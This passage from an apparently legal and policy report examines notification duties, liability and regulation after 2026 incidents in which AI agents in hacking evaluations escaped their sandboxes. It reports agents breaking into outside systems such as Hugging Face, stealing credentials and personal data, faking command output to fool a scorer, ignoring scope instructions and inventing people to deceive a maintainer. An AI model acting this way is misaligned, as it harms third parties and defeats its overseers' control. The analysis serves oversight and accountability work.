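The companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so they had no reason to change the credentials Claude had taken, and stolen credentials work until someone replaces them. The company with the matching name also suffered repeated attacks. If someone had noticed the first attack and warned the company, it might have avoided the others.

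OpenAI missed a similar chance. On 26 May its agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens, and around the same time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access. If OpenAI had traced that access and told Hugging Face, the platform would have had about six weeks to search for exposed tokens before an agent found 14 in a public dataset on 10 July.

A victim that doesn't know who attacked it also has to prepare for the worst. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that the attacker's identity can affect what a company tells its clients, how its insurance responds, and whether it has to report the incident. The title refers to the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, but Hugging Face's uncertainty lasted about a week, from 13 July, when it shut the agents out, until OpenAI called on 20 July. During that week it had to assume the attacker might be a criminal who would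 sell the stolen data or come back with the stolen credentials.

The delay also harmed OpenAI. It was in touch with Hugging Face on 17 July, but its test was still running two days later, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

### Which incidents California and New York cover

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Testing companies such as Irregular and state testers such as AISI are not developers, so the company whose model they were testing would have to report the incident.

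The duty covers a developer's frontier models whether or not they are on sale, so it can apply to a test of an unreleased model. The law also covers risks from unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

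The difficulty is the definition of an incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI argue that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires no injury but sets three conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

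- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

- The way it does so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the first condition was met, because in July the public did not know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The August reports make it easier to show that it was met, because they describe agents faking the output of their commands. But the scorer that the agents meant to fool did not exist, so a lawyer could still argue that the agents subverted nothing.

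The second condition is probably met, since no task in ExploitGym calls for deceiving OpenAI. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion by saying that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If every evaluation were exempt, developers could ignore almost any warning sign that appeared before release.

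The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the intrusion was far from causing harm on that scale and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat. The argument that it was met is that hundreds of agents had organised an attack that no human directed, and that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

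At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to require reporting of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That conclusion is defensible under the third condition, though Snow's remark does not specify which condition the hack failed to meet. The state's attorney general is investigating the hack separately.

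Another gap is that the fourth category counts only deception aimed at the developer. It would not cover what happened in AISI's test, where Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a software maintainer.

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, as does Illinois's SB 315. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but its act does not take effect until January 2027. The shorter deadline wouldn't have helped in this case, because the definition would have raised the same doubts.

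Even a legally required report might have given the state little information. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. They also object that a developer may have to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived anyone or risk has increased, even though the report is meant to start that investigation. They would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn about risk from an event, and let developers send a brief notice first and the details later.

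A simpler trigger would be a developer's model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. OpenAI could have applied that test on 20 July and Anthropic on 24 July, without determining what the models intended. The test would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and all the known break-ins from Irregular's environments, but not Kimi K3's download of public files. The state would receive some reports of minor incidents, which seems a small burden if the first report is short.

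OpenAI has moved closer to critics of SB 53. It opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The EU AI Act and unreleased models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission could not fine providers for breaking it until August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion.

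A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, defines "undue delay" in days. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the deadlines are five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the five-day limit applied to the Hugging Face case and began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July. It informally briefed the Commission well before then, but that briefing may not count as a formal report.

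Whether OpenAI had to report depends on which model the Commission looks at. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

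OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage, appears to fall under both exclusions. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model and that only a few employees used it, for internal research. The Commission could respond that a company puts a model into service when its own staff start working with it. That argument would be stronger for a model that writes a company's code every day than for a research prototype.

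GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exclude from the Act because, even with reduced safeguards, it was a model that OpenAI already had on the market. It played a small part in the attack, but one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server and obtained temporary credentials. If the Act applies to the Hugging Face case, Sol's involvement is probably the reason.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and a recital describes a special regime under which providers can run such trials of high-risk systems. The exception therefore doesn't apply to a test just because it reached the internet. OpenAI planned a test in a closed environment, and an escape doesn't turn such a test into a field trial. Even if the exception did apply,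 it would remove only the exclusion in Article 2(8). Article 55 would still not apply to an unreleased research model, because such a model falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model.

AISI's test is closer to the exception, because the institute chose to connect its agents to the real internet. But AISI is a British government body and did not provide the models, so any duty under Article 55 would fall on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tested.

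The third question is whether the harm was a "serious incident". A European Commission (2025) draft guide to the term covers high-risk systems and explicitly excludes general-purpose models. The Hugging Face intrusion could count as a cybersecurity breach or as serious harm to property. The wiki is harder to classify because the agents stole nothing and TNW found no measurable harm, so no deadline obviously applies.

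The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had nevertheless filed a formal report about the wiki, but did not disclose when. That date is needed to judge whether there was undue delay. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament quoted by Benton, wants the AI Office to run its own evaluations instead of relying on companies to report themselves. The wiki case supports his view, since outside researchers made the incident public while OpenAI was keeping it quiet.

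*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission has added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could help when a company knows about an incident and stays silent, but it can't help if nobody inside the company has noticed the incident.

Companies may also hesitate to report because they fear a report will count against them. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose AI models dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar assurance for notices to victims would probably encourage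 testers to send them sooner.

### Why data-breach laws start with the victim

Data-breach laws place the first duty on the company that lost the data. California requires hacked companies to disclose the breach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally requires a company to tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach.

Making the hacked company report a breach makes sense for ordinary crime, because the company knows whose data it held and how to reach those people, it was responsible for protecting the data, and the intruder won't report the crime. In an evaluation accident, however, the intruder is an AI system belonging to an identifiable company that has a detailed record of what was taken, and the victim may not know that anything happened.

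For example, Opus 4.7 took the personal data of users of the company with the matching name. A duty that starts with awareness could not start until someone told the company, and that notice would have started the 72-hour period. A company that received only a vague warning would have to use most of that time finding out what the tester already knew.

Cameron describes a comparable problem from November 2023, when an attack on the IT provider CTS disrupted between 80 and 200 British law firms, according to press reports at the time. The firms had their own duties to notify people, but they depended on CTS for the facts, and CTS had not yet established them. After an evaluation accident, the tester can find most of these facts in its transcripts, so it has less reason to delay giving them to the victim.

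It would be sensible to keep the victim's duty and also require the tester to warn the victim as soon as the tester has good evidence of unauthorised access. The victim would still inform its customers and regulator, because a tester in another country may not know who the customers are or which law protects them.

### Emergency response teams and the Morris worm

A tester abroad may know only the victim's internet address. National computer emergency response teams exist partly to handle such cases. The tester, or the team in the tester's country, sends the address and the time of the attack to the team in the victim's country. That team identifies the network operator or owner and passes on the warning in the local language. The owner is also more likely to trust its own national team than an unknown foreign company.

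The first such team was set up after an experiment got out of control. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. He meant it to spread without disrupting the machines. Each copy checked whether a machine already had the program, but one time in seven it installed itself regardless, so that administrators could not block it by making machines falsely report that they already had it. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until machines became unusable. A common estimate is that the program infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

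Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Administrators at different universities worked out the remedy but had no central place to share it. Later that month the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such events. Other countries founded their own teams, and since 1990 many have belonged to an international forum, FIRST, so they know whom to call.

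These teams could have helped in several of the 2026 cases. A national team might have found a contact at the company that Anthropic struggled to reach. Teams could also have sent warnings to the owners of the roughly 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned, since contacting them all by hand would be impractical for one company. AISI did work through a national team, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

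Response teams also relay public warnings. ThaiCERT, Thailand's response team, published *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July, the day OpenAI named itself as the source. Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens was five days old by then. A warning that passes through several organisations can take days, so a tester that knows how to reach a victim should contact it directly and inform the response team at the same time.

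Software platforms offer another route, since they can message an account's owner without revealing who it is. AISI notified users through GitHub, and Anthropic gave PyPI the technical traces of its malicious package. But a platform may not pass everything on. In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it was notifying the owners of the services. The account holders needed to know too.

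### What a useful notice contains

OpenAI's new response plan will specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but the company's published description gives no deadline for these notices and doesn't list what they should contain. A tester should report what it knows on the first day, especially which credentials, if any, were exposed, and add the rest as it investigates. A complete notice would contain the following.

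- Addresses. The victim needs every internet address and domain name the agent's traffic came from, including relays.

- Times. The first and last contact, with the time zone, tell the victim which part of its logs to search and preserve.

- Accounts used. These include accounts that the agent created and accounts it took over. Naming the second kind clears innocent people, such as the account owner at Organization 1.

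- Data taken or changed. The notice should separate what the agent read, copied, altered and deleted, and explain where any copies are now. If the data is personal, the victim also needs to know how many people it concerns and, if possible, where they live, so that it can meet its own legal deadlines.

- Files left behind. The tester should list every script, account and scheduled task that the agent created, because the owner might otherwise miss them.

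- The way in. Other attackers can use the same weakness, so the victim needs a description precise enough to fix it. The tester should send this privately.

- A contact. The victim should be able to reach a named person who can open the transcripts and answer questions. It also needs a way to check that the notice is genuine, such as calling a number on the tester's official website, because a message from a stranger about a break-in looks much like an attempt at fraud.

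## Legal liability and who bears the cost

Notifying victims quickly helps them limit the damage, but they still pay for the clean-up unless the law makes someone else pay. Liability rules also affect how carefully testers work.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator plans 10,000 runs, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing outsiders a loss of $2 million. The expected loss is 10,000 × 1/20,000 × $2 million, or $1 million. Better isolation would cost $600,000 and prevent 90% of that loss, or $900,000, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But if the evaluator bears only a fifth of such losses, for instance through damage to its reputation, isolation would save it only $180,000, so it would not spend the $600,000.

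The evaluator would buy the $600,000 isolation if it bore more than two-thirds of the $900,000 in losses. A liability law could therefore give it enough reason to buy isolation without reaching every case, but the law would have to make testers pay most of the time. That is difficult because a victim must notice the attack, identify the tester and then win in court or settle. If liability were the evaluator's only cost and half of all losses led to full payment, isolation would save it $450,000, which is less than the isolation costs.

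In this example, an evaluator also has about a 61% chance of finishing all 10,000 runs without causing any loss. If that happens, it may wrongly conclude that its environment is safe.

### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

A person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face criminal charges. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the case would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the remark and explains why a prosecution would be hard.

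The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) lists its offences. A person commits the most basic one by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected.

| Element | OpenAI's internal test | Tests at Irregular | AISI's test |
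|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer | Yes | Yes | Probably, since an agent's code ran in GitHub's containers |
| No authorisation | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Information obtained | Source code, credentials, datasets | Credentials, personal data | No theft reported |
| Intent by a person | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

A charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would be hard to bring. Prosecutors can charge a company or its staff but not a model, and the staff meant their agents to attack practice targets. Under Justice Department rules that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not connect its test with the intrusion at Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told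 Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute.

Cohen and colleagues think a charge is possible under another part of the Act, which has a recklessness standard. They argue that a company might be reckless if it runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside. However, this offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage.

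Both cited precedents are limited because the defendant planned the access, though not the damage, whereas OpenAI planned neither. Robert Morris wrote his 1988 worm to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to disrupt them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the manufacturer had sent its customers' cars an update that allegedly caused unintended damage.

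Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an accident could claim ignorance. After several incidents, a developer knows what its agents can do. But knowing about a risk is normally closer to recklessness than to intent. Kajunju's argument is stronger when harm is almost certain. A tester that repeated AISI's experiment with the same model, prompt and open connection would know that some runs would very probably go out of scope, and a court might well treat that as knowledge.

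Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Section 1 applies only if a person causes a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no sign of such intent in the Hugging Face case. It adds that the law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause real harm. Section 3 does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised. AISI's staff opened the connection deliberately, which brings them closer to the offence than OpenAI's staff, but they authorised attacks only on the simulated network.

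Victims can also sue under the CFAA. They must first show that someone violated the Act, so they face the same problem with intent. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent design of software.

An executive order of June 2026 directed the US attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would change that. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would be liable. So would a developer that knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Developers who commission hacking tests could hardly deny knowing about those abilities. The dispute would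 then be about whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is also the main question in negligence.

### Negligence

Negligence does not require intent. The claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused it a loss as a result. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, considers negligence a better fit for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI chose to switch off its classifiers in an environment that could not contain the models.

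**Duty.** Courts accept that people must take care not to injure strangers or damage their property. American and English courts are more reluctant to recognize this duty when the loss is purely financial, partly because one accident could then produce an almost unlimited number of claims. Most of the known losses in 2026 were purely financial, such as staff time and forensic work. A deleted account or an altered code repository looks more like damaged property. An intrusion also has an identifiable victim, which weakens the worry about unlimited claims.

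The harm was most **foreseeable** to OpenAI, which had both the published warnings about ExploitGym and its own June alert. Irregular apparently did not know that its environments were connected to the internet, but anyone could have predicted what a hacking agent might do with such a connection. AISI began its test four days after OpenAI's announcement. Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in this position to find it harder to claim that it did not know of the risk.

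American courts often decide what counts as **reasonable care** by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. In the invented example, the evaluator would be negligent because it declined to spend $600,000 to prevent $900,000 of expected harm. The case against Irregular would be simpler, since checking whether each machine can reach an outside address costs almost nothing. OpenAI could argue that it did not know about the flaw its agents used in July. It would have more trouble defending its decision to return to the same package service after agents had broken through it twice.

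AISI's argument that its settings were common practice would help it but not settle the matter. In 1932 Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't either. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a related point about OpenAI in the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026). He suspects that staff were not alarmed when an agent got around its limits in May because they saw agents try such things all the time. If so, that would hurt OpenAI in court, because frequent near misses make an accident easier to foresee.

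Cohen and colleagues advise that, before reducing safeguards, companies record their risk assessment and the containment measures they are relying on. Such a record can be a good defence, especially if the company acted on its assessment, but it also proves that the company knew about the risk.

### Small losses and expensive proof

Hugging Face has a better claim than most victims because it can document what it spent on specialists, staff and new machines. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' transcripts and $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A court would normally award only the company's own provable losses, which are probably far smaller.

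Under negligence law, a defendant is liable for harm caused by an avoidable mistake, but the victim might get no compensation if an AI escaped on its own and no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. This is close to the reverse of The Next Web's argument that OpenAI would owe only an apology if the cause was an engineer's mistake rather than a machine escaping on its own.

Many other losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. If each of the roughly 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned had spent $50 checking an alarm, the total would be $450,000, but nobody would sue over $50. Sinan Can Demir, the student who exposed the malicious code in AISI's test, lost some time and for a while doubted his own judgment, but courts rarely compensate either harm. People whose data an agent copied may also struggle to win damages, because American courts often reject claims based only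 on the fear of later misuse.

Proving a case can cost more than the loss itself. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion worked unpaid and used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI provided that access free of charge, as Salib explains in the podcast. A court can order a company to hand over its transcripts, but a small business could not afford to analyse them on that scale.

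Legislators could deal with small losses by setting a minimum payment for every unauthorised intrusion. They could also require a tester that has not kept adequate records to prove that it took reasonable care. Both rules would bring testers' share of the losses closer to the two-thirds needed in the example.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, victims have to prove that the activity caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful everyone is.

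*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI should be classed as an ultrahazardous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails will never be perfect, so some risk to other people's computers will remain. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Companies would also have a strong reason to develop better safeguards, because they would have to pay for every accident.

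Porcaro acknowledges the main legal objection, that the doctrine traditionally covers activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not data theft or financial loss. A court could extend it, especially if an attack had physical effects, such as shutting down hospital equipment.

The 2026 incidents raise a further objection to Porcaro's argument. Blasting is dangerous even when everyone takes care, but Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. If testers can remove nearly all the risk by disconnecting a test, testing in general is not abnormally dangerous. The argument is stronger when a capable hacking model runs without classifiers and can reach outside the test environment through some service. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in such a service, and ordinary care can't reliably prevent that. Strict liability limited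 to connected tests would also encourage testers to work offline.

Legislatures could settle the question by statute. A model bill for American states, summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable. It would allow class actions, which suit small losses spread over many victims, and give victims six years to sue from when they discover the injury. Counting from discovery matters because someone whose system an agent entered in January might not have heard about it until August or later.

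### When liability discourages useful tests

An evaluator that pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit may run too few tests. Suppose the evaluator in the example gains $650,000 from its test, the public gains $5 million from the warning the test provides, and the only costs are isolation and liability. Under a negligence rule, the evaluator spends $600,000 on isolation, which counts as reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. It comes out $50,000 ahead and runs the test. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay that $100,000, so it would lose $50,000 and cancels the test. The public avoids $100,000 of expected harm but loses a warning worth $5 million.

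This argument is less convincing for the largest developers, which need the results to design their safeguards and would probably test anyway. It applies more to universities and small testing companies. They have less money, and one large judgment could put them out of business.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for past incidents. If every break-in Anthropic found in its old transcripts had automatically led to a large payment, its lawyers might have advised against searching. A good rule would reduce damages for testers that look for incidents and warn victims promptly, and increase them for those that conceal what they find.

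One compromise is to reduce liability for testers who meet a standard of care. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would do this for critical harms. It would protect a developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. But publishing a protocol does not contain a test, so protection would be easier to justify if it depended on specific containment measures, such as two independent layers of network blocking, a check of every connection before the first run, and logs kept for a year.

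Such a standard is hard to write because evaluation methods are still developing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposed framework for federal regulation because its most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. CNA's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* reports that senators were discussing a general duty of care for AI developers in September, but that Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

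The best combination for hacking tests is probably negligence for testers who meet a published containment standard and strict liability for those who don't. In the example, the evaluator would buy isolation and still run the test. But victims would bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm unless insurance or a fund covered it.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance can ensure that a small testing company can pay damages. It can also encourage care if the insurer bases the premium on how well the company isolates its tests. If the evaluator in the example were fully liable, an insurer would need to charge at least $1 million to cover the test without isolation, but only about $100,000 with it. The evaluator would then buy isolation for $600,000 to save about $900,000 in premiums.

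Insurers aren't yet well placed to do this. Zick points out that existing cyber policies are written for human attackers, and advises companies to check whether theirs cover harm their own AI systems do to third parties. Insurers may start asking for evidence of containment before they renew a policy. But they have few past incidents from which to calculate a price, and a sandbox they considered safe may not contain a model released six months later. A single fault at a shared supplier can also lead to claims against several developers at once.

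A compensation fund could pay victims who can't identify the tester or prove that it was careless. The United States has a similar fund for vaccines, which benefit nearly everyone but injure a few people. A tax on each dose finances payments to the injured, who don't have to prove fault.

A levy of $10 on each of the 10,000 isolated runs would cover the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. A flat levy would give testers no reason to be careful. Charging $100 for a run without isolation and $10 for a run with it would match the expected harm and again make isolation worth buying. The fund would be hard to administer because someone would have to count the runs, check the isolation and reject false claims. Victims would also need to know what happened before they could claim, so the fund would work only alongside a duty to notify them.

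### Dividing responsibility in the Irregular case

At least four kinds of participant can contribute to such an accident.

- The testing company. Irregular was in the best position to find the open connections and the matching name, so it would probably bear a large share.

- The developer. Anthropic supplied the models and relied on Irregular's configuration to contain them. If the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies, rather than a mistake by Irregular alone, Anthropic's share would be larger. OpenAI and Meta could face similar claims, since neither has said that it checked the environment.

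- The host. A company that only rents out machines usually can't see that a test has gone wrong. It should bear little or nothing unless it ignored a complaint or had promised to block outside traffic.

- The benchmark author. Irregular designed its own scenarios, so here the author and the testing company were the same. A separate author would be responsible for a dangerous fault that it knew about and did not disclose, but not for how somebody else connected the test to the internet.

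An outsider can't easily work out these shares without access to the contracts or the configuration. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. The Institute for Law & AI recommended this rule to Congress for harms involving AI. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply it along an AI model's whole supply chain and treat the developer as the manufacturer of a product, unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

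Companies can shift the final cost through an indemnity, a contractual promise by one party to cover the other's losses. A developer with more bargaining power could use one to shift all the liability onto a testing company with 35 employees. If the losses exceeded what the testing company could pay, either victims would go without compensation or the developer would have to pay the rest. The developer might also take less interest in checking the environment. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would therefore void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. A developer could still promise to cover its testing company's losses, which seems reasonable because the developer has more money and decides whether to switch off the classifiers.

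### When the victim is abroad

Suppose a Californian developer's model attacks a German company during a test conducted from Israel. The German company must first decide where to sue. A German court would be convenient, but a foreign defendant may dispute its jurisdiction. American courts, for instance, often ask whether the defendant deliberately directed its conduct at the place where the harm occurred. In an evaluation accident, the model chose the target and the developer may not have known which country it was in, so intent is again hard to prove.

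The court then has to choose which country's law applies. Courts in the European Union usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred to such claims. A Californian court would weigh the connections and interests of the places involved. The choice could decide the case, since countries differ on whether a victim can recover purely financial losses and how long they have to sue.

If the developer had no assets in Germany, the company would have to win there and then ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. Californian courts enforce many foreign money judgments but can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. Suing in California from the start would avoid this problem and give the company access to broad American rules on disclosing evidence, but it would have to pay for lawyers abroad. If it sued in Germany, it could still ask an American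 federal court to order a developer in the United States to produce evidence for the German case, possibly including transcripts.

Government testers are also harder to sue abroad than private developers. A British company harmed by an American developer could sue the developer as it would any other business. But if an American harmed by AISI's test sued in the United States, they would have to overcome the immunity that foreign governments usually have there. Whether Britain would owe the United States anything is a separate question of international law.

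The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by defective ones sue, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. If a court could not reach the developer, as may happen when the developer is foreign, a deployer might be liable in its place and could later try to recover the money, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, including its developer. An American start-up that tested a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 could therefore be liable in the developer's place. This rule would do little for the German company, because the defendants are outside the reach of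 German courts.

### Investigations and bills so far

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public prosecutions over these incidents or lawsuits by affected parties. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effects on young people and mental health, not over the hacking incidents, although Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions both.

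State officials have used consumer protection law to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop certain advanced hacking tests until it showed that it could run them safely. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, one of the subpoena's 16 requests is for evidence of harm to "any person", without limiting this to Alabama. Another is for the name of everyone who ever raised a safety concern about a model test, which could discourage employees from raising concerns.

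The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. One question is whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unauthorised actions during tests. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

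The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggests that the developers who instruct AI agents are liable, and rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with wills of their own. *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, in The Straits Times, reports him saying that audit trails show the systems followed their instructions. That poorly describes the Hugging Face case, where agents ignored the instruction to use only the intended flaw. But his conclusion about liability doesn't depend on that description, because a company can be responsible for using a dangerous tool carelessly even if the tool does something nobody asked for.

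The FTC would still have to show that the incidents fall under consumer law. To call a practice unfair, it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson insisted on this requirement in an earlier AI case. The direct victims here were mostly companies, and the known harm to individuals was small. It might be easier to show that a developer made misleading claims about its safety. Even if the FTC succeeded, it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this law, so an order governing future tests is more likely than payment to the victims.

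Zweifel-Keegan adds that the investigation also covers METR. If outside investigators expect to face legal trouble themselves, fewer may offer to examine incidents without pay.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy in the week of 4 December, addresses the problem most directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim would not have to prove that anyone intended the attack. In the Irregular case, such a rule would place liability on Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta even if the testing company had made the mistake, and they could then try to recover part of the cost from that company.

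In the invented example, such a rule would close the gap if victims recovered more than two-thirds of their losses. The rule could also discourage some useful tests unless Congress combined it with a containment standard. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The draft's prospects are uncertain. It has one Republican sponsor, and President Trump said in September that existing law gives the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

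## International law and cooperation between states

A company that can't easily sue a foreign tester can ask its own government for help. That government could bring a claim against the tester's state, or use any arrangements the two states have for warning and compensating each other. Both options depend on which countries were involved, and much of that information is not yet public.

### Which countries the incidents touched

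Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) places the machines behind the Hugging Face intrusion in an American data centre. For the other tests, the country where the computers were hosted is not public.

| Case | Developer | Tester | Computing host | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
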